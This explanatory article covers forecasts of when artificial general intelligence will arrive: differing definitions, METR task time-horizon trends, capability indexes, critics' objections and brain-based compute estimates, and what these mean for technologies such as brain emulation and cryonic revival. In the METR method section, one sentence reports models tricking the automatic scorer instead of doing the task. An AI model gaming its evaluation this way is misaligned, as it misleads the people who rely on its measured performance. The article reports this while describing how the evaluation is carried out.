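# Forecasting the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and what the date means for technologies that depend on it

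## What an AGI forecast predicts, and which technologies wait on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people can. Researchers, AI companies, professional forecasters and online crowds all publish estimates of when it will arrive. These estimates, called timelines, differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving and partly because they use "AGI" to refer to different events. In November 2026, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz listed half a dozen such events in his newsletter, thezvi, including the first system with some stated ability, an effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out.

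The date matters outside AI because people expect AGI to make other technologies possible, such as manufacturing that places single atoms and the revival of people preserved at low temperature after legal death. A forecast for any of these includes the uncertainty in the AGI forecast, along with any vagueness in how that forecast defined "AGI".

### A forecast is a spread of dates

A careful forecaster spreads probability over all the years in which AGI could arrive, instead of naming one, and leaves some for the possibility that it never does. Suppose she gives a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, 50% by 2038, 90% by 2085 and 94% by 2100. Her median date is 2038, because she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived by then. Her 80% interval runs from 2029 to 2085, with 10% of the probability before it and 10% after it. She gives a 6% chance that AGI does not arrive this century.

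Real forecasts can be just as lopsided. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, forecast when AI would fully automate coding. His median was mid-2032, and his 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085, which is five years before the median and more than fifty after it. The interval stretches further on the late side because arrival cannot come before today but can come arbitrarily late. His model gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062, and he moved both later, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. He has since moved his dates much earlier.

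Many headline dates are also conditional, which means that they hold only if something else happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is a clear case. The institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026, and the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. The institute then asked for dates on the assumption that it does arrive before 2100, and the median answer was 2050. Multiplying each conditional chance by 80% gives the overall one:

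| By the year | Chance, if AGI comes before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' existing answers therefore imply an even-odds date of around 2057, about seven years later than their "2050", if we draw a straight line between the points for 2050 and 2065. This estimate is rough because it multiplies one median by another, and no single expert need hold the combined view. The upper end of an 80% interval can't be calculated from these figures, because a fifth of the probability lies beyond 2100 and the institute didn't ask for dates that late.

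Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the forecast that drew most attention in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they expect AI that can replace AI researchers to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. If companies or governments do slow it that much, the absence of such AI in 2027 will not show that the forecast was wrong.

### Where forecasters set the bar

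One way to define AGI is by examination. Metaculus, a website that pools its members' forecasts, does this in two questions of different difficulty. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, which now goes by the name of the first "weakly general" system, sets four tests that a typical college-educated person could pass easily. One unified system must do all of the following:

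- pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is a machine, at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms, on less than 100 hours of play.

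The harder question concerns the first "general" system. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the Metaculus criteria, again sets four conditions, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, and a test of robotic manipulation. Only some humans need to be able to pass the tests. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a career advice organisation, argues that this definition is too strict in one way and too loose in another. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system could do most remote jobs and still fail. But the criteria don't cover working alone for long stretches or having new scientific ideas, so another system could pass and be of little use in an office or a laboratory.

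Other forecasts define AGI by the work it can take over. Katja Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against human performance in 2025, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This standard is demanding because falling short in a single occupation is enough to delay the date.

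The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a series of milestones and defines some of them by what an employer would choose. An Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists, roughly, once a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is what the project means by "AGI", equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work.

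Other definitions compare AI with different people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI" and compares it with Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research treats Anthropic's prediction as the only official AGI timeline from an AI company, and is sceptical of it.

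Because these milestones have such different requirements, one forecaster can consistently give a different date for each. A milestone that requires everything another does, and more, cannot come first, and its probability by any given year can be no higher. TED-AI must match top experts at virtually everything, including the AI research that a SAR automates, but a SAR might still be poor at other work, such as law. Lifland and colleagues call a SAR likely in 2027 but give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* showed a wider gap, with a median of October 2027 for that system and a listed date of July 2032 for the first general system.

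Some gaps between forecasts are harder to explain. The researchers in Grace's survey gave a median of 2047 for AI that can do every task and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. 80,000 Hours sees no clear reason for the gap, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Perhaps the respondents thought people would keep some jobs, such as the priesthood, that machines could do but nobody wanted them to. Or perhaps they did not think hard about either question, in which case neither date deserves much weight.

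Forecasts also differ in which event resolves them. Metaculus dates the arrival of its weakly general system to the first public account of what the system can do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half of its panel would agree that AGI exists, so its dates include the time it takes to persuade them. A company could use a SAR for months before either event.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

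OpenAI began rolling out its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and some journalists reported that AGI had arrived. In its announcement, OpenAI made the narrower claim that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the benchmark came out in March, the best AI score was about half a percent.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for Astra on launch day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores came from the same model run with different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its task. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with a harness that included features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view as it works.

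The fair figure for ranking Astra against its rivals is 62.7%, but it is less clearly the right one for judging whether AGI exists. Metaculus asks about a "unified software system" and the Forecasting Research Institute about a commercial one, and either could include a good harness. But even the foundation that awarded the 99.9% said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large claims for language models, disputed that Astra is AGI, as the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported on 7 September under the headline *AGI has arrived*.

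There is a respectable case that AGI is here or close if it is defined by the weakly general tests. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* notes that GPT-4, a model from 2023, could already beat most high-school students at college entrance exams and solve Winograd schemas, which leaves the Turing test and the video game. The case is weak under the definitions based on work, because scoring well on short puzzles does not show that a system outperforms the best tenth of accountants, translators and radiologists. The article's October 2026 update credits Astra with saturating the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but still judges AI to be further from human level in most fields outside coding, cybersecurity and mathematics. Lifland and colleagues, who expect very fast progress, still placed SAR in the future two months after the launch. Nobody had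 shown by then that AGI had arrived under the definition that opened this section, which covers nearly all the cognitive work people do.

### Why computing power enters twice

A developer trains a modern AI model by passing data through a network of adjustable numbers, grading the output, adjusting the numbers to improve it, and repeating this over trillions of pieces of data. Each step consists of arithmetic operations, called FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s, by contrast, is the number of operations a machine performs each second. 80,000 Hours explains that more training compute allows a larger network and more data, and that each tenfold increase in compute has historically brought a steady gain in performance. Compute matters to a forecast first because someone must have enough of it to build AGI.

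The second is that running AGI also takes computing power. The figures here are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A data centre that sustains 10²⁰ FLOP/s can complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months. If one copy of the finished model needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to work at the speed of a person, the same machines can then run 100,000 copies at once. If each copy needs a thousand times as much, they can run only 100. AGI would arrive on the same day in both cases, but only the first would add a large workforce.

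Running costs can decide whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose a model costs $400 an hour to run and matches a professional who costs $60 an hour. It fails the Forecasting Research Institute's test, which sets the ceiling at five times the human cost, or $300. If the price of computing halves, the same model passes. A model also often does better when it can work on a problem for longer, but this raises its running cost. OpenAI found that its model o1 kept gaining accuracy on coding problems as it used up to 100 times the usual computation. The first systems to reach a given threshold may therefore be too expensive to be widely used.

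### Technologies that need AGI and technologies it would hasten

A dependent technology is one that people expect to need AGI, or to come much sooner with it. These two expectations have different consequences for a forecast.

A technology that needs AGI cannot arrive before AGI does, so its probability of existing by any year is at most the probability of AGI by that year. On the expert panel's figures above, a technology that needs AGI at the institute's standard has at most a 20% chance of existing by 2039, however easy the remaining steps may be. It will never exist if AGI is never built. This limit doesn't apply to a technology that AGI would only speed up, because human researchers might develop it without AGI. A long delay to AGI would push back the likely date of such a technology but would not rule it out.

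Four cases cover most of the range.

**Life extension** is one of the technologies that AGI would speed up. Biologists already study ageing, and they could develop a treatment that slows it without AGI.

**Brain emulation**, which means running a model of a particular brain on a computer in enough detail that it behaves as that brain would, does not by definition require AGI either. It could even come first. An emulation of a capable person could do that person's cognitive work, so a large and varied enough group of emulations would itself meet some definitions of AGI if it were cheap to run.

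K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular manufacturing, which would build products by placing atoms or molecules under programmed control. Human chemists and engineers could in principle develop it without AGI. But an industry that copies its own mines, factories and power plants without human workers would need machines to plan, diagnose faults and improvise repairs. A machine that could do all of that for a whole economy would be close to AGI.

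**Revival after cryonics**, the practice of preserving people at very low temperature after legal death, comes last in this sequence. The usual proposals rely on molecular-scale repair or brain emulation, so AGI would affect the date of revival mostly by affecting when those technologies arrive.

It also matters which threshold each of these technologies depends on. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could bring a century of scientific progress in a decade, but ties this to widespread automation, including robots, rather than to the first system that passes a test. The Metaculus definition is a poor guide to office work because it includes a robotic condition, but that condition makes it a better guide here, since a person or robot still has to slice the brain tissue, run the trial on ageing mice and assemble the first molecular machine. A SAR is an expert in AI research but not in anything else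 these projects need. If one arrives in 2027, the date of a working brain emulation will still depend on the lag between AGI and a technology in use, much of which is laboratory work.

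## Extending the trend in what AI systems can do

To extend past progress to AGI, a forecaster needs a measure that can compare models released years apart. Ordinary test scores can't do this for long, because once a model scores close to 100%, later models can't score much higher. Forecasters rely most on a measure from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR records how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's 50% time horizon.

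### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience, to complete each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. The easiest tasks, such as answering a question about a programming language's syntax, take seconds. The hardest take about 30 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of repairing the control software of a robot whose wheels slip.

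METR then gives the same tasks to a model, along with software that lets it use tools and run commands. The model tries each task six times, for about a thousand runs in total. Staff look for runs in which the model tricked the automatic scorer instead of doing the work, and correct those scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. It is easiest to write in terms of odds:

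odds of success = (h ÷ t)ᵏ

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1 to 1, which is a 50% success rate. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so if k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If k is smaller, the 80% horizon is a smaller fraction of the 50% horizon.

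The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average over tasks of about that length, not its chance on each one. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The task times also reflect people who are new to a project. METR's testers know nothing about a project beyond its instructions, so METR compares them with new hires or freelancers, who take longer than someone who already knows the code.

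### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

Lee gives METR's 50% time horizons for models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The 80% horizon for GPT-5 comes from METR's report, as relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, gives the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and the technology writer Ramez Naam gives the one for Claude Mythos Preview in *The Real World vs the Graphs*.

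| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 1 hour |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 4 hours |

GPT-5's two figures come from different sets of tasks. When METR enlarged its set in January 2026, the model's 50% horizon rose to about three hours. METR (2026) acknowledges that using different tasks slightly changes the quantity it is estimating.

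The published doubling times differ mainly because they are measured from different starting years. METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. The writer Dror Poleg cites METR's later results file, which gives a doubling time of about 188 days over the whole series and 129 days since 2023. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts it at about three and a half months for models since 2024. Over a year, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3, and doubling every three and a half months multiplies it by nearly 11.

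METR's curve assumes that every doubling of task length is equally hard, so going from 3 minutes to 30 counts the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without this assumption. It finds that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while above that range difficulty rises steadily with length. The climb from GPT-4 to o1 was therefore easier than it looks on METR's chart. Yet progress was faster on the harder tasks that followed. The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6. If anything, Fithian's correction makes the recent acceleration look more real.

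METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it was using in May 2026. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and the best models had begun to solve the longest ones. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to 66. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 hours or to 20. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the set contains few very long tasks and that METR has often had to guess how long they take people. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task costs $8,000, and Lee doubts that many good programmers would give up weeks of work to try.

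METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update added much longer tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Lee's straight-line projection in April had put week-long tasks in 2027. Both accounts are second-hand, and the human times for the added tasks are estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than GPT-4's four minutes.

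### Capability indexes and saturated benchmarks

The time horizon covers software and closely related work. For a broader measure, forecasters use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It combines 37 benchmarks into one score, by a method borrowed from the statistics of exams. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, each model has a capability C, and the expected score is

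1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

Epoch AI believes that the index has risen faster since early 2024. Todd asked whether Mythos Preview was above even this faster trend. Outside estimates put it at about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, which is on trend. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI, it represented about six months of progress in two months. A reader pointed out in a comment on Todd's post that both results rely on Anthropic's data. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Anthropic had been behind, so Mythos Preview was a big jump over its earlier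 models but an ordinary step for the industry as a whole.

Naam reports a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five ECI points. Forecasters use such rules to guess the horizons of models that METR hasn't tested, but the rules are rough. Todd inferred from Mythos Preview's AECI score that its 80% horizon was about six hours, and it turned out to be four.

An index like this needs new benchmarks, because models quickly approach the maximum score on old ones. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Scores can't go much above 93%, since about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, then helped to write a much harder set of expert questions called Humanity's Last Exam. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) puts the best score on it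 at about 5% at the start of 2025 and 25% later that year. By April 2026 Gemini 3.1 had reached 44.7%. In 2025 the best score also rose from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath and from 75% to 85% on GPQA Diamond, a science test at PhD level. In 2026 models solved the hardest tier of FrontierMath and much of ARC-AGI-3.

AI's progress in mathematics may since have gone beyond benchmarks. In late November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. If the proof stands, it is hard to argue that language models can only rearrange what people have already worked out. But a computer can check a proof, just as it can check a benchmark answer, so developers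 can train models on millions of such problems. They have no comparable way to train a model to choose a good research question.

### Success rates on real research at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports how well the company's agents do on tasks its own researchers give them. It used an AI classifier to judge whether each attempt succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates rose in most groups between January and July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a researcher to step in at least once.

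In November a follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents finish the work on their own. Between March and October the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also gives 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. These figures seem at odds with OpenAI's September claim that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, but that claim is about work under human direction, which evidently still matters.

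Naam converted the data into time horizons. His 80% horizon for OpenAI is 16 minutes, after adjusting upwards for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and broken tools. His figure for Google, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini Argon, is about nine minutes. The horizons that forecasters infer from ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

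Part of the gap comes from timing different people. METR times people new to a project, and Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the project could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's task lengths are those of its own staff, a factor of three or four remains, which the messiness of real work could easily explain.

His claim about growth is harder to settle. OpenAI's researchers have been handing over higher-level tasks as the agents improve, so a "three-hour task" in October may be harder than one in March, and a success rate that barely moves could hide real progress. The answer also depends on which success rate one follows. METR's formula can turn OpenAI's two published bands into horizons, if we take the middle of each band (on a logarithmic scale) as typical:

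| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Both camps are partly right on these numbers. Agents went from rarely finishing long tasks to finishing a good share of them, at close to METR's pace, while the length of task they could be trusted with hardly changed. But the 80% row is fragile because it extends a curve from tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of a quarter of an hour, and two points can't show whether the curve has the right shape. If the October figure for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% doubling time would have been under eight months.

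### From a trend to a date

If a horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a given length is

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. Suppose the threshold is a month of work, or 167 hours, at 80% success. Mythos Preview's 4 hours must grow by a factor of 42, which takes 5.4 doublings. At four months each, that is 21 or 22 months from April 2026, or early 2028. Naam's figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI must grow by a factor of 626, which takes 9.3 doublings. That is 37 months from October 2026, or late 2029.

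| Present 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Months, doubling every 3.6 | Months, doubling every 4 | Months, doubling every 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours (Mythos Preview, METR's tasks) | 5.4 | 19 | 22 | 38 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI, Naam's adjustment) | 9.3 | 33 | 37 | 65 |
| 9 minutes (Google) | 10.1 | 36 | 40 | 71 |

The starting point affects the forecast less than the doubling time does. Four hours is fifteen times as long as 16 minutes, but if the horizon doubles every four months, starting from the lower figure delays the forecast by only about 16 months. If the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work did double every 19 months, a month-long task would be more than fourteen years away. If it doubled every eight months, the task would be about six years away. Naam's 16 minutes is therefore the less important half of his argument, and a year or two of further data from OpenAI would do more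 to settle that argument than refining the starting figure.

The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. Todd notes that many people expect the trend to steepen, because a model that has learned to plan and correct itself over several weeks has most of what it needs to work for several months. One of his readers replied that this isn't true of people, since a junior developer who can deliver a feature in a few weeks isn't necessarily ready to lead a project that lasts years. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 better than either a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. It didn't fit a curve that levels off, because progress had not yet slowed, and before a slowdown begins, small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

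Reaching the threshold would not by itself amount to AGI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a commentary on METR's 2025 paper, argues that readers mistook a forecast about month-long software tasks for one about most jobs. METR makes the same point, and expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

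### Whether the trend could stop short of AGI

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after the Mythos Preview result, Gary Marcus objects that the horizon ignores reliability. He says that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. He is right that the bar matters. If we take Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% horizons as exactly 16 hours and 4 hours, k is 1, and the odds of success reach 99 to 1 only for tasks of just under ten minutes. METR says it would need many more tasks, including very short ones, to measure the 99% horizon properly. It expects that horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed similar trends. If so, unreliability delays AGI by some number of doublings but doesn't prevent it. OpenAI's data gives some reason to doubt that the trends are similar, since the 80% horizon there seems to have lagged behind.

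Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. If a model has a small chance e of going wrong at each word, the chance that it is still right after n words is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. This assumes that mistakes are permanent, but models now run their code, detect failures and fix them. METR's 2025 paper names greater reliability and the ability to adapt to mistakes as main reasons for the longer horizons. Models have also improved on the kinds of puzzles that critics liked to cite. In 2025, Second Thoughts cited ARC-AGI-2, a visual reasoning test that nearly every model then failed; GPT-6 Astra has since done well on its successor, ARC-AGI-3. Results in coding and mathematics can't refute LeCun's other main argument, that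 a system trained on text never learns how the physical world behaves.

The objection about messy goals has held up better. METR rated its longer tasks for messiness on a scale of 0 to 16. Second Thoughts reports an average of 3.2 and a maximum of 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists what METR's tasks leave out: other people to work with or against, scarce resources, and mistakes that have consequences. He also thinks the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative to support the chart. That complaint affects the exact number of minutes more than the growth, since METR tests every model on much the same tasks. What the tasks leave out could affect the growth too, if models improve fastest at tasks a machine can score. METR found that agents do substantially worse when a person judges their work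 as a whole than when an automatic check scores it.

For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results clearly useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of inflated claims about AI, welcomed the new tasks and said he wasn't surprised.

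An experiment from earlier in 2026 suggests that automatic scoring isn't enough for models to do well at a task. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR set six models to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The goal is clear, but contestants had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two, so further progress required ideas that nobody had tried. METR estimated, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 for each further 1% of speed, most of it on ideas that fail. With up to $10,000 a run, the best two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the others did worse. That is close to what people would gain with the first few thousand dollars, but well short of what they would gain with the full $10,000. Newer models might do better, but this result is more discouraging than a long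 time horizon would suggest.

The last objection is that models don't learn on the job. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave this as one of his reasons when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Unlike an employee, who remembers last month's mistakes, a model starts each task with only what its training and instructions supply. The gap between METR's newcomers and people who know their project is a rough measure of this disadvantage. If the gap is as much as tenfold, closing it would take 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the recent pace, so models might overcome it just by continuing to improve. Good notes might also make up for it. Neither would help with skills that nobody has written down and people learn only by practising.

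Karpathy's estimate that AGI is a decade away is hard to reconcile with METR's chart. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will double 30 times in ten years. That would multiply it by about a billion and turn GPT-5's three hours into more than a million years of work. Anyone who expects AGI to take that long must think that the trend will slow down a lot, or that a model could have an enormous time horizon and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

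## Estimating how much computing AGI needs

An older method than extrapolating time horizons is to estimate how much computing AGI will need, then find the year in which a developer could afford it. Forecasters based their estimates of the computing needed on the human brain, because it is the one system that already does all the cognitive work people do.

### Comparing computers with brains

In 1997 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain by scaling up from the retina. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and robot vision programs at the time needed about 100 instructions for each detection. A computer would therefore need about 10⁹ instructions per second to match a retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second.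 He expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

In 1999, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the human brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second for each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020, and a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029.

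Moravec's hardware forecast was fairly accurate. A $1,600 graphics card from 2022 performs a little over 10¹⁴ simple operations per second. Kurzweil's price forecast was too low by a factor of about a hundred. The graphics card did not bring AGI, because hardware as fast as a brain is of little use until someone has trained a model worth running on it.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough estimate of the brain's speed. Joseph Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when AI might match people, and he consulted more than 30 experts. He used four methods. The first is to count signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce what one signal does, the total is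 10¹³ to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The second, like Moravec's, is to scale up from artificial systems that do the work of one part of the brain. The third is based on energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so the brain can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The fourth is based on how fast the brain moves information around.

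Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's abilities, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times as much. Copying a particular brain may take far more computing power than matching its abilities.

### Six guesses at the cost of training

Carlsmith's figure is a running speed, and a forecast also needs to estimate how much computing training takes. Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague, did this in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), the most influential AGI forecast of the early 2020s. She asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made six guesses at how much computing that training would take with the algorithms of 2020, each based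 on a biological quantity. The table follows the summary in Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, and gives a range where that summary and Cotra's draft differ by a factor of ten.

| Anchor | What sets the training compute | Median, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹–10³² | 35%, shared with long horizon |
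| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷–10³⁸ | (see above) |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

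The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 32. Cotra's median is ten thousand times higher, partly because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. Google's PaLM soon showed that she was right to go above 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimates that training PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and PaLM was nowhere near AGI.

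For the evolution anchor, Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm and assumed that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. At 10⁴ FLOP/s per worm, the total over a billion years is a few times 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Most of the weight is on the three neural-network anchors, which Cotra calculated with this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × KPᵅ

F is the computing the model does in one "subjective second", the time it takes to handle as much material as a person handles in a second. Cotra set it at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times Carlsmith's figure. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. She put it at about 3 × 10¹⁴ by assuming the same ratio of computing to parameters as in existing networks. KPᵅ is the number of training examples such a network needs. Cotra took K and α from experiments on smaller networks and got about 22 trillion examples.

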